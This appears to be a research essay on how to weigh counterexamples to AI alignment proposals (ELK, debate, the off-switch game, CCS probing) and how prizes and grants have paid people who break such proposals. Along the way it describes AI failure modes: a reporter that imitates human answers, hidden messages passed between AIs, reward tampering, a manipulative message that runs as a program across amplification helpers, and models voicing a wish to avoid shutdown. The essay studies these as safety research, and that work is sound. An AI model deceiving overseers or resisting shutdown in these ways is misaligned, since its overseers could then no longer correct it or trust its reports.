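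A student objects by taking a triangle out of the middle of the network. This removes a face but no edges or corners, so the total changes and the last step of the proof fails. But the cube still satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a step of the proof but not the conclusion. Another student then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 is 4, not 2. This is a global counterexample, because it refutes the formula.

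Local counterexamples can be hard to answer. The teacher first adds a single word, so that only *boundary* triangles are removed. The student then removes eight of the cube's ten triangles in an order that leaves the last two disconnected, which changes the total again. The teacher then claims only that some suitable order exists, and a third student points out that nobody has said how to find it. The mistake that Chen, Li and Xun found in the 2025 debate proof was also local, but it needed only a corrected definition.

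Some objections reach only one implementation, as with Guan and Hou's failed debates between very small models.

### Assumptions and probabilities

The hollow cube satisfies everything the class had said about solids, and the formula still fails. Someone then has to find the unstated assumption responsible, which *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), summarising Lakatos's method, calls the "guilty lemma". Here it is the assumption that the solid will stretch flat once a face is removed. The next step, as the philosopher Gregory Currie describes it, is to add that assumption to the theorem as a condition. The formula then covers fewer solids, and the hollow cube is no longer an exception. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate is similar, since it makes explicit which arguments the protocol cannot handle.

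How likely a failure must be to count as a decisive counterexample depends on what the builder claims. Under the worst-case standard, one plausible failure is enough, but a builder can claim only that a method will probably work. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski discusses a builder who assumes that at least one of several coin tosses will come up heads. The breaker replies that they could all come up tails. With ten coins, this happens about once in 1,000 tries, which may be too often if the result is a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the chance is small enough to ignore.

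One unlikely counterexample can also be a sign that many others exist. If a breaker could describe 50 unrelated ways for a plan to fail, each with a 1% chance, the plan would have about a 40% chance of failing. Demski therefore asks whether similar cases might together be too probable to dismiss.

He also warns against reading a breaker's claims as predictions. The claim that a reward signal cannot rule out an AI that tampers with it does not imply that AIs trained by reward will tamper.

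A commenter on Demski's post thought the game encourages a related mistake, in which players treat one speculative danger after another as settled and end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter would rather find out which training conditions lead an AI to model its own feedback process, since people can study some of this now. Demski agreed that a builder may answer a breaker by running a test, but he doubted that results from today's systems would carry over to much more capable ones. A test is therefore most useful when the disputed assumption is about systems that already exist.

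### Repairs, families and second opinions

A counterexample is decisive, rather than a nitpick, when even the least damaging repair would seriously weaken the proposal. This damage is easy to underestimate because a repair may take only a sentence to state. For example, requiring both debaters to write out their whole arguments gives up the very long arguments that people wanted debate for. A reviewer should ask what the repaired proposal can no longer do, what it newly assumes, and how many more resources it takes to run.

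A counterexample is also worth more if it rules out many similar proposals, which Demski thinks breakers should aim for. He concludes that it is good news for the builder when a capable breaker responds to an informal plan with a fiddly technical objection, because a breaker who knew of a simpler and more general failure would have used it. The exception is a breaker who suspects the whole plan is doomed but can find only small faults. Demski thinks those faults are still useful, since they rule out specific versions of the plan one at a time.

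An objection is easiest to reproduce when it consists of numbers, as Gillen and Harwood's did. If the objection is a story about how the proposal fails, a reviewer could give a second researcher the proposal and the breaker's assumptions, but not the ending, and see whether the researcher arrives at the same failure.

### The six cases compared

Most of the cases contain several objections, so the table takes one from each.

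| | ELK report | ELK prize | Debate | Off-switch game | Natural latents | ARC's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Train on easy questions | Reward answers that help another AI | Let AIs argue before a judge | Make the robot unsure what people want | Resample a latent | Explain a network's behaviour |
| Objection | Human simulator | Hidden messages | Obfuscated arguments | Sign error | Very rare outcomes | Brute facts |
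| What it refutes | Main claim | Main claim of the simple version | The hope of checking any long argument | The wider argument, not the theorem | A supporting theorem | A planned step |
| Do the assumptions allow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if debaters have limited computing power | Only those of the wider argument | Yes | Unclear, because the method is unfinished |
| Is it likely enough? | Yes in the worst case, otherwise unknown | Yes, such channels are nearly always available | Yes, people did it for every question studied | Some error is likely, but the 10% rate is invented | Any case is enough | Yes, realistic models learn from real data |
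| Cheapest repair | None has survived | A few fixed answers that must be consistent | Reject fragile arguments | A hard-coded button | A different measure of error | Accept brute facts only about the data |
| Cost of the repair | Unknown | The reporter can say less | Loses proofs that need every step | The robot must be unable to avoid the button | It may be the wrong measure | A more ambitious agenda |
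| Does it defeat a family? | Training on human labels alone | Versions with free wording | Protocols that treat human judgment as a black box | Designs that trust the robot's model of people | Bounds of this kind with any fixed factor | Any use on realistic models |
| Have others reproduced it? | By argument only | By argument only | Partly, through a later proof | Anyone can redo the arithmetic | Yes, the theorem's authors did | An ARC researcher agreed |
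| Verdict | Decisive in the worst case | Decisive only for the simple version | Decisive | Depends on the claim | Decisive for the theorem | Open |

The natural latents entry is a hard case because the same numbers are a global counterexample to the resampling theorem and a local one to the conjecture it supported. A reviewer in October 2025 could not have known whether the conjecture, which was the claim people cared about, would survive. It did, but the counterexample was still decisive because Wentworth and Lorell had to replace the theorem and find another route to the conjecture.

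Whether Carey's sign-error counterexample to the off-switch game is decisive depends on what a funder is paying for. It is irrelevant to a grant for extending the theorem, but it is a serious problem for a grant to build robots that people can reliably switch off. An applicant who proves the theorem but promises such robots should have to respond to the counterexample.

The ELK prize shows the danger of judging a group of proposals together. Someone who considered hidden messages a decisive objection to the basic idea would have rejected the prize-winning entries that restricted the reporter's answers, but dismissing the objection as a nitpick would have meant overpaying for the other entries.

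"Open" in the last column means that we don't yet know whether ARC's agenda survives. Neither Matolcsi nor ARC can settle that until there is a finished method to test.

### An objection confirmed by theorem and experiment

Unlike any of the six cases, an attack on contrast-consistent search (CCS) combines a proof with an experiment on a working AI system. CCS is a method for finding what a language model knows without supplying any right answers.

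Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, answer each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They record the model's activations for each version and subtract the averages for all the "Yes" and all the "No" versions, so that the last word does not give the answer away. A probe, which is a small formula fitted to the activations, then gives a probability that each version is true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

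loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Burns and his co-authors argued that the method finds truth because few other features of a model would be this consistent.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten data sets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting their bias towards one answer. When misleading examples in the prompt cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS stayed above 82%.

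*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the consistency argument fails. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. A probe could give 1 and 0 when the question has the property, and 0 and 1 when it does not. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero, the best possible score. The paper also proves that, after a small correction to the formula, anyone can change a probe's answers to any pattern without changing its loss.

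The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a probe as simple as the one in CCS can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three models, fitting each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, they gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews, ending half the prompts with "Banana" and half with "Shed". The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

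Adding "Banana" to text is artificial, so the researchers also tried a more natural change. They added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half the CCS probes predicted her answers about companies, while doing well on other topics.

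The effect was harder to produce in a model trained to follow instructions, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before it was clear. They also acknowledged that a probe might be detecting a repeated word in the prompt rather than Alice's belief, but in either case it is not detecting the model's knowledge.

The objection refutes the reason for trusting CCS on questions nobody can check, but not the 71.2% result, and CCS may still be useful where people can check its answers. The crudest case, a distracting word in the prompt, has a simple repair. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) group similar activations and subtract each group's average, which removes much of the word's effect. With random words in the prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on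 the right answers. They say that the repair does not separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it is simulating, which is Alice's problem. They also tried three different models and failed to reproduce one of the earlier results, on the topic-classification data used for the companies experiment.

Farquhar and colleagues predicted that later methods would have similar trouble, and so far the evidence supports them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a different method and a test designed to defeat it, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. This is a mild result, since no model could have inferred that preference. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They added distractions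 such as a character's opinion or extra punctuation to maths problems, and also tested methods that learn from labels on easier questions. No method was reliable, and combining methods helped only partly.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) also treat the wider problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define honesty using diagrams that relate an agent's training environment to its own picture of the world. They identify giving answers that people would judge true, as the human simulator does, as a natural but undesirable behavior for an agent to learn. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still builds on CCS, though it calls the method's stability unclear when someone rephrases a statement.

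### How judgement goes wrong

A builder can make almost any counterexample disappear by changing what the words mean. In Lakatos's classroom, a student called Delta answers the hollow cube by declaring that a polyhedron is a surface, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra. Others offer two pyramids joined along an edge, then a picture frame, and Delta invents a new definition each time. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. To end the argument, another student proposes defining a polyhedron as any arrangement of polygons that satisfies the formula. The formula would then be true by definition, and we could learn nothing more from it.

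One of the mathematicians who described the hollow cube had noticed crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection, and those crystals would exist under any definition. A counterexample in AI can be checked in a similar way, by asking whether the problem remains after a change of definition. Defining a "properly uncertain" robot as one that never rules out the truth would exclude Carey's faulty robot, but a programmer could still build that robot by accident. The definition helps only if the builder also says how to tell, before switching a robot on, whether it qualifies.

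Breakers stretch words too. In Lakatos's dialogue, one student offers a cylinder as a polyhedron, with three "faces", two circular "edges" and no corners. The teacher says the two sides have to agree on what their terms mean before a counterexample can be an objective criticism, then asks for a case that satisfies even the strictest definition on offer. A reviewer can do the same when a builder and a breaker disagree about what a model "knows" or when a person has been "deceived".

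Vague proposals cause the opposite error, because they can look strong when nobody has managed to attack them. If the builder answers every objection with "that isn't quite what I meant", the breaker has nothing to refute. When a student breaks the teacher's second version of the proof, the teacher admits that this reply would save face but be dishonest, and publicly replaces the claim. A reviewer can ask the builder to write down in advance one result that would make them give up the proposal. If they can't, the absence of counterexamples is not evidence for the proposal.

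Other objections fail because they would rule out any proposal. In the discussion under his post, Demski suggested that a large enough network might already contain a part that models the training process and aims for a good score, and that training could strengthen that part. The commenter replied that someone could say this about "literally any loss function", including a perfect one. Such an objection cannot help a funder choose between two training schemes, because it counts equally against both.

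That doesn't make the objection false, as the commenter conceded while rejecting the argument for other reasons. Demski thought designers would probably need to score what happens inside a network as well as its output, which would be a different kind of scheme. So a funder should set a universal objection aside when comparing similar schemes, but consider it when deciding whether to fund that kind of scheme at all. The simplest way to spot such an objection is to apply it to a rival proposal, or to a method that already works, and see whether it applies just as well.

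### What it is worth paying to find out

Suppose a funder is about to make a $500,000 grant when someone raises an objection. The funder thinks there is a 20% chance that it is fatal, meaning that the project would produce nothing of value, and a specialist could settle the question for $20,000. These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented. If the funder would cancel the grant on bad news, the expected gain from asking is

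0.2 × $500,000 − $20,000 = $80,000

The check would be worth paying for if the objection had more than a 4% chance of being fatal, since 4% of $500,000 is $20,000. It is worth less once the project has started: if the funder has already spent half the money, the check gains only 0.2 × $250,000 − $20,000 = $30,000. Cheap checks should usually come first. If another objection has only a 3% chance of being fatal but can be settled for $1,000, checking it saves an expected $15 per dollar spent, compared with $5 for the $20,000 check.

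Specialists also make mistakes. Suppose this one misses 30% of fatal flaws and mistakes a nitpick for a fatal flaw in 10% of sound projects. Suppose also that a sound project is worth $800,000 to the funder, which is $300,000 more than it costs.

| Effect of the check | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels a doomed project | 0.2 × 0.7 × $500,000 | +$70,000 |
| Cancels a sound project | 0.8 × 0.1 × $300,000 | −$24,000 |
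| Specialist's fee | | −$20,000 |
| Total | | +$26,000 |

If the specialist wrongly condemned more than about 21% of sound projects, the funder would do better not to ask.

The calculation also depends on what "fatal" means. Suppose the specialist confirms a plausible failure case, but it would arise in only 5% of the systems that people might build. A funder who wants a method that usually works should still make the grant, because a 95% chance of $800,000 is worth $760,000. The $20,000 check would have been wasted, because it would not have changed the decision. A funder who wants a method that works even in the worst case would have reason to cancel after the same finding.

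## How breakers have been paid and credited

That example is unusual, because funders have rarely hired a specialist to settle one objection. Most breakers in the six cases earned a salary for broader work. Barnes and Christiano worked at OpenAI when they found obfuscated arguments. Carey wrote his paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had its own approach to shutdown. ARC employed Matolcsi to advance the agenda he ended up criticising.

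A salary suits breaker work because nobody has to know in advance whether a flaw exists. The hope of a prize would hardly have paid for Barnes and Christiano's debate experiments. The drawback is that employers choose the targets. In all these cases, the employer either had helped develop the proposal or favoured a rival to it. A proposal without such an employer may never face a serious attack.

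Prizes and grants can reach people outside these organisations. Five programmes besides the ELK prize have paid for breaker work, or at least invited it:

| Programme | Total | Individual awards | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–19 | $60,000 | $1,000 to $7,500 | New ideas about alignment |
| Christiano's prize, 2018 | $10,000 | $2,000 to $5,000 | Evidence that his own approach was doomed |
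| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | $61,000 in main prizes | $5,000 to $16,000 | Progress on two chosen problems |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 | $25,000 to $50,000 | Challenges to the funder's views on AI |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 | At least $200,000 planned | Typical grants of $5,000 to $35,000 | Anything that improves understanding of corrigibility |

### A prize for proving the sponsor wrong

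Christiano came closest to paying for counterexamples directly. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach, iterated amplification, would fail. Many other people favoured a similar plan, and he wanted to find any fatal problem as early as possible.

Christiano already knew of many possible problems, so he wanted critics to describe one, try the plausible fixes, and show that they kept failing. He accepted strange assumptions, as he later did under his worst-case standard. A commenter asked how anyone could show that no fix exists for a problem that is only informally defined. Christiano replied that he wanted an informal argument for an informal conclusion. He doubted that a mathematical proof would convince anyone by itself, because people have so much freedom in how they formalise the problem.

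Wei Dai won $5,000 for a post and discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for part of a comment, and a user called William_S won $2,000 for explaining a design constraint. Christiano described William_S's entry as a clarification rather than a new observation.

Langlois's point takes up only a few paragraphs. Christiano hoped to protect an amplified system from malicious messages by dividing its work among many helpers, each of which sees very little. A message long enough to manipulate a person might then never reach any single helper in full. Langlois replied that many simple helpers working together can behave like a general-purpose computer. An attacker could write a message that acts as a program, and the helpers would run it without any of them being corrupted. This resembles return-oriented programming, a hacking technique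 in which an attacker strings together fragments of code already on a machine instead of adding new code. Langlois credited William Saunders with the further point that helpers who see less may also find it harder to recognise an attack.

The argument does not show that anyone could find such a message for a particular system, and Christiano called it an "intuition pump". He did not abandon amplification, but he said the contest had clarified his thinking and shown him where he needed to explain his work better. That is a modest result if the aim was to find a fatal flaw, but $10,000 is not much to pay for it.

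He also listed earlier criticisms that had changed his mind. One comment made him lower his goals for protecting amplified systems, and a post by Jessica Taylor left him sceptical of an entire approach to fixing a theoretical model of prediction. None of these criticisms used advanced mathematics. A short comment can matter a great deal to the person whose work it criticises but leave almost no public trace unless that person mentions it.

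### What the AI Alignment Prize chose

Christiano also funded a more general contest. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about aligning smarter-than-human AI, with Christiano making the final decision. Someone asked whether a paper could win by arguing that alignment was less of a problem than people thought, and was told that it could.

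The contest ran for four rounds, which drew over 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. Work about failure won first prize in each of the first two rounds. Scott Garrabrant won $5,000 in the first round for classifying the ways that pursuing a stand-in for a goal can go wrong, as when a school raises its test scores without teaching its pupils more (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won the second round's first prize, also $5,000, for a detailed account of possible sources of misalignment (*Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners*, 2018). Both entries give a breaker places to look for flaws, but neither is mainly an attack on one proposal.

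Stuart Armstrong, who introduced utility indifference, entered both an impossibility result and constructive work in the second round. He and Sören Mindermann had proved that nobody can work out what a person wants from behaviour alone. If someone always orders cake, they might like cake and choose well, or hate cake and always choose what they like least. Both explanations fit every order, and Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong won $3,000, and the organisers praised him for both finding gaps in the idea of human values and suggesting ways around them. Their announcement names his post on resolving conflicts in human values and refers to other posts without specifying them. It does not name the theorem, though the theorem may have helped him win.

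Carey also won prize money, but not for his sign-error paper. He had published it by September 2017, and the first round accepted only work that first appeared from 3 November onwards. *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019) reports that he won $2,500 in the final round for *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, which, judging by its title, proposes fixes.

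Alexander Turner's award in the third round shows how a breaker can be left out of the record. Turner had proposed whitelisting, in which an AI may cause only those side effects that appear on an approved list. Demski commented that its most damning failure seemed to be "clinginess", meaning that an AI that counts everyone's changes against itself has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Turner had expected the problem to take him all summer, but he found a solution after about five hours of work on a flight and spent eight more writing it up. The solution became part of his winning work. Demski could not have won for his comment, because entrants had to submit their own work and he never entered it. In the next round, he and Garrabrant shared $7,500 for essays on agents that are part of the world they reason about.

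### Why the organisers stopped

The third round had only 12 participants, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev paid $10,000 to two of them. They ended the contest after the fourth round because participation kept falling. Slepnev added in the comments that working on a project that wasn't growing was not fun, and that he had no good ideas for making it grow. He thought people would not do good work for just a chance at $5,000, and that prestige would attract them more but was harder to provide. LessWrong, the forum that hosted the contest, also lists the organisers' time among the bottlenecks.

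After the second round, a commenter complained that some readers had stopped entering because the winners were mostly people who would have done the same work anyway. That round's top prize had gone to a 67-page paper that was obviously under way before the contest. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that he wanted a world where people who do good alignment work have plenty of money. If organisers paid only for work that would not otherwise exist, every winner would have to argue that their entry met this condition, whether or not it did.

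The prize did lead to some writing that might not have appeared without it. Garrabrant's classification had been in his drafts for months, about 20% finished, and he said he probably would not have completed it otherwise. Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 in the third round for a research agenda, said much the same about her essay. She usually avoids publishing anything without a substantial theorem. A small prize could also be enough to get breakers to publish objections they have worked out but not written up.

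### An impossibility result that won $11,000

Later contests made it clearer that a negative result could win. AI Alignment Awards, a pair of contests that opened in 2022, invited entries on goal misgeneralisation and the shutdown problem. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For the shutdown problem, entrants could propose a solution or "identify new challenges" that would make corrigible agents hard to design. The organisers aimed the contests mainly at people who had never done alignment research.

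According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), seven of the 118 entries won final prizes. One was Maximilian Snyder's proof that two reasonable-sounding rules for an agent contradict each other. He won $11,000. The rules are:

- If two actions make shutdown equally likely, prefer the one with the higher expected score.
- If one action has a higher expected score both when shutdown happens and when it does not, prefer that action.

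The first rule asks the agent to do its job well when its choice has no effect on the chance of shutdown. The second stops it from sacrificing any of its score to change that chance. Snyder's proof uses a choice between four actions, and the following numbers, invented for illustration, produce the contradiction:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
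|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C, because 1 is more than 0 and 11 is more than 10, and D to A for the same reason. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so whichever action it picks, it would rather take another.

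The result means that every design for an indifferent agent has to break at least one of the rules, but it does not refute any particular design. Nate Soares, who judged the entry, expected it to be useful because a reviewer can ask which rule a new proposal breaks and how its designer justifies breaking it. He added that impossibility results have often helped researchers see where to look next.

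The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley, who combined a negative result with a proposed fix. He proved two theorems which together imply, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. The theorems depend on several conditions, and he looked for the one a designer could most plausibly drop. He chose the condition that an agent can rank every pair of options, which people often violate. For example, someone torn between two careers may stay torn after one employer adds $100 to the salary. Thornley proposed training agents to lack a preference in the same way between being shut down earlier and later. He said his training method was speculative, but that people could at least test it cheaply and safely.

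Soares praised Thornley for dividing the problem into separate assumptions, though he wanted a shorter entry that went deeper into the consequences of dropping one. Thornley's and Snyder's entries differ in many ways besides the repair, so the $5,000 gap between them shouldn't be read as the price of a repair. Thornley used his own theorems to decide what to build, which shows why it is hard to pay for breaking and building separately.

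An empirical critique by Ethan Perez and his colleagues also won a prize. They used language models to write tests of other language models, and found that more training on human feedback can make a model express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. That training is a standard way of making models behave as people want, so the finding counts against relying on it alone. The organisers divided the $6,000 prize among three of Perez's colleagues because he had advised the project.

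### Paying for arguments against the funder

The best-paid contest rewarded criticism of a funder's views about AI rather than of alignment proposals. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, offered prizes for considerations that might change its views about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions and six winners, two each at $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

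Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for arguing that investors in financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. If investors expected either enormous wealth or extinction soon, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates should be higher. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment. Both entries challenge reasons to worry about AI rather than alignment proposals, but they could affect which proposals a funder thinks are worth paying for.

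An entry could win without making a decisive objection. The judges disagreed with some of the winning entries' conclusions, and sometimes liked an entry because it stated a view they rejected clearly enough for others to discuss. When a commenter asked whether the winners had changed any minds, Schukraft replied that he would not interpret them as having moved the judges' views "a ton". The payments therefore don't show that the critics were right, but a funder could still reasonably pay for such entries, since it learns something from hearing the best objections and finding them unpersuasive.

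An earlier funder, the Future Fund, published a table in 2022 listing its positions on several questions about AI and how far an argument would have to move each one to earn a smaller or larger prize. Critics therefore knew in advance what they had to achieve, although the judges would still have decided whether their own minds had changed. The fund collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that November.

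### Grants for work that may find nothing

Grants are awkward for breakers, because applicants have to describe the work before they know whether the flaw exists. It is easier to apply for money to develop a method. Something close to this happened with natural latents, where Harwood's government grant paid for a project that began as an attempt to prove a conjecture.

A grant to test a method can avoid this problem if either answer is acceptable. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, with 60 awards in its first round. One funded team is studying a way to make a model's training more predictable, and will also examine whether that predictability gives people enough control to steer training towards aligned solutions. If it doesn't, the grant will have funded breaker work without anyone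 having applied to do it.

*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) explicitly lists impossibility results and mapping where corrigibility breaks among the work the fund wants. The fund also encourages applicants to study the risks of corrigibility as well as its promise. In the comments, the fund's manager, Max Harms, writes that he "would love to fund negative results" and has already set aside prize money for one of his critics. He says he might also reward a good argument that corrigibility research is harmful, especially if it changed his mind. A commenter had just argued that it is harmful because an obedient superintelligence would put enormous power in a few hands.

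Harms plans to spend about half the money on prizes for finished work, and his reasons apply well to breakers. Judges can see what the research achieved, and researchers do not have to write an application. Breakers also do not have to promise a result, but a prize gives them no income while they look for one. Harms hopes to address this by starting projects with a grant and adding a prize if they turn out well.

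*Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* (2026) reports over 100 applications requesting a total of about $2.5 million. Eight were funded, for a total of $132,000, or $16,500 on average. Harms thought many of the rejected applicants deserved funding. He had separately paid $27,000 in prizes to six researchers. He makes these decisions alone, and says in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026) that he had never made grants before.

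Two of Harms's rules would exclude some breakers. Theoretical work must interest people who make decisions about real AI systems, so even a counterexample that refutes a technical proof might not qualify. To avoid conflicts of interest, Harms also gives nothing to current staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, so Carey's critique of CIRL would have been ineligible.

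### Forms of credit

Researchers also work for credit, which they need to get jobs and grants. The strongest form of credit in the six cases was authorship, which Chen, Li and Xun received for correcting the 2025 debate proof. Barnes and Christiano got a different kind of recognition, because people kept using their name for the problem, "obfuscated arguments".

Gillen and Harwood received less formal credit. Lorell's public thanks were generous by forum standards but are hard to list on an application. Demski's comment about clinginess received even less credit, and the prize announcement does not mention that it prompted Turner's repair.

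Builders can easily correct this by stating in a repaired proposal which objection it answers and who raised it, even if the objection was made in a comment. Funders could then trace a successful repair back to the breaker, as Dalrymple did informally when he asked ARC to give part of his ELK prize to Viteri.

### How cryptographers treat a break

Cryptographers treat breaking a scheme as a full research result. One example is the attack that ended SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. In July 2022, the US standards agency NIST kept SIKE as one of four candidates for further study in its search for new standards. At the end of that month, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) described an attack on SIDH, the method underlying SIKE.

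Two people using that method each choose a secret route between mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and publish where the route ends. They also publish what the route does to certain known points, which the other person needs to complete the exchange. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to show that an eavesdropper can reconstruct the secret route from those extra points. Their program recovered a key at SIKE's lowest proposed security level in about an hour on a single processor core.

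SIKE's designers soon acknowledged that it was insecure, and NIST dropped it and chose another of the same four schemes in 2025. Microsoft, whose researchers had helped to design SIKE, had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a smaller version, and the new program did so in about six minutes. The prize was as large as a first prize in the Worldviews Contest, but its judges had almost nothing to decide. Castryck and Decru also won the best paper award at Eurocrypt 2023, a leading cryptography conference, so the attack brought them the kind of prestige that Slepnev had found hard to supply.

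This depended on conditions that alignment research mostly lacks. SIKE's designers had published exact settings and said how much computation an attack on each should need. By contrast, when Christiano announced his 2018 prize, he admitted that he had not stated his ideas clearly and that a critic might therefore struggle to explain what was wrong with them, even if they were "totally wrong-headed".

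The cryptographic scheme was also public, so anyone could download it, run the attack and see that it recovered the key. Most alignment proposals can't be tested this way, but the few that can have been much easier to settle. Wentworth and Lorell accepted that their resampling theorem was false soon after checking it numerically, and Farquhar and colleagues could test CCS on working models.

It was also clear what "broken" meant. An attack that recovers the key with far less computation than the designers claimed breaks the scheme, whoever carries it out. Corrigibility researchers don't yet have a shared test like this. While AI Alignment Awards was offering up to $100,000 for progress on shutdown and a related problem, a researcher who had worked extensively on corrigibility commented that its technical side was mostly solved. He cited papers with mathematical proofs, but noted that some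 of them define corrigibility differently from one another. Another commenter warned that machine learning researchers would not take the contest's judges seriously because the judges had so few publications in the field. The choice of judges matters much less when anyone can check a break for themselves.

Even these conditions do not guarantee that someone will find a flaw quickly. The method behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and the attack that broke it relied on extra points that its users had always published. Once the attack appeared, cryptographers could tell which other schemes it affected. Related schemes that do not reveal these points survived, and research on them has continued.

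## Whether breaking is undervalued next to building

Cryptographers worked on the method behind SIKE for eleven years before Castryck and Decru broke it. If someone had found the same attack in the first year, much of that work would never have happened, but the finder could not have shown how much effort they had saved. This is the main reason to suspect that people undervalue breaking. A breaker's contribution is mostly work that other people no longer do, which is harder to point to than a method someone has built.

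### How much work a break saves

A rough formula makes the dispute easier to follow:

saving = n × t × w

Here n is the number of people who would otherwise have worked on the flawed proposal, t is how long they would have taken to find the flaw, and w is the share of their work that the flaw makes useless. Suppose four researchers would have worked on a proposal for six months before finding the flaw, and half of that work would have been useless. A breaker who shows them the flaw at the start saves 12 months of research. If they would have found it after a week, the breaker saves about half a month.

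The natural latents case comes closest to supplying real values. Gillen and Harwood's counterexample took them about 20 hours, plus a few days of checking. Wentworth and Lorell might have taken much longer to find the flaw, since they had already dismissed similar cases. But w was well below 1, because the conjecture they cared about turned out to be true. Even if the counterexample saved two people only a month or two of work, that would be several times the hours spent on it.

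The formula leaves out what people learn from a break. The discovery of obfuscated arguments ended one hope for debate, but it also revealed the problem that Brown-Cohen and his colleagues address with their 2025 protocol. It is hard to say how much credit for that protocol belongs to the people who found the problem.

Sceptics can reply that one of the three numbers is often close to zero, in which case breaking a proposal saves almost nothing. n is zero if nobody would have used the proposal, t is zero if the builders already know about the flaw, and w is zero if the flaw is a nitpick. Outsiders often repeat what insiders already know. Matolcsi's colleagues had discussed his obstacles before he published them, and even the ELK contest, which asked for new proposals, mostly drew approaches that ARC had already considered.

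These replies are right about many individual objections, but people other than builders also use objections. ARC's researchers knew about the problem of brute facts, while a funder or a job applicant might not have. A counterexample to one proposal can also apply to later ones. The human simulator was first a counterexample to the simplest way of training a reporter, and everyone who proposed a better way then had to deal with it.

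### Cheap breaks and expensive ones

Breaking a proposal can be very quick. After about five hours of reading the ELK report, one researcher took about an hour to produce a proposal and a counterexample to it. If the work is this easy, a funder has little reason to pay more for it, because enough people will do it anyway.

The hour is a poor guide to how much work breaking takes in general. This researcher already knew a lot about AI alignment, and found that this knowledge helped with understanding the report and producing the counterexample but mattered much less for the proposal. That suggests breaking the proposal took more expertise than building it. The researcher had also not checked whether the proposal would survive the counterexamples ARC already had. One of the ELK report's co-authors, who did not work at ARC, estimated that producing a proposal and its counterexample would have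 taken about 20 hours, half of them spent reading, and would have had roughly an even chance of winning a $5,000 prize.

Some of the most important breaks took much longer. Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments only after repeated experiments, and Matolcsi wrote his critique after 15 months at ARC. People will not do work like this in their spare time, so a funder who wants it has to pay for it. An objection that takes an hour may be just as valuable but needs less support.

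### Careers and the cost of criticism

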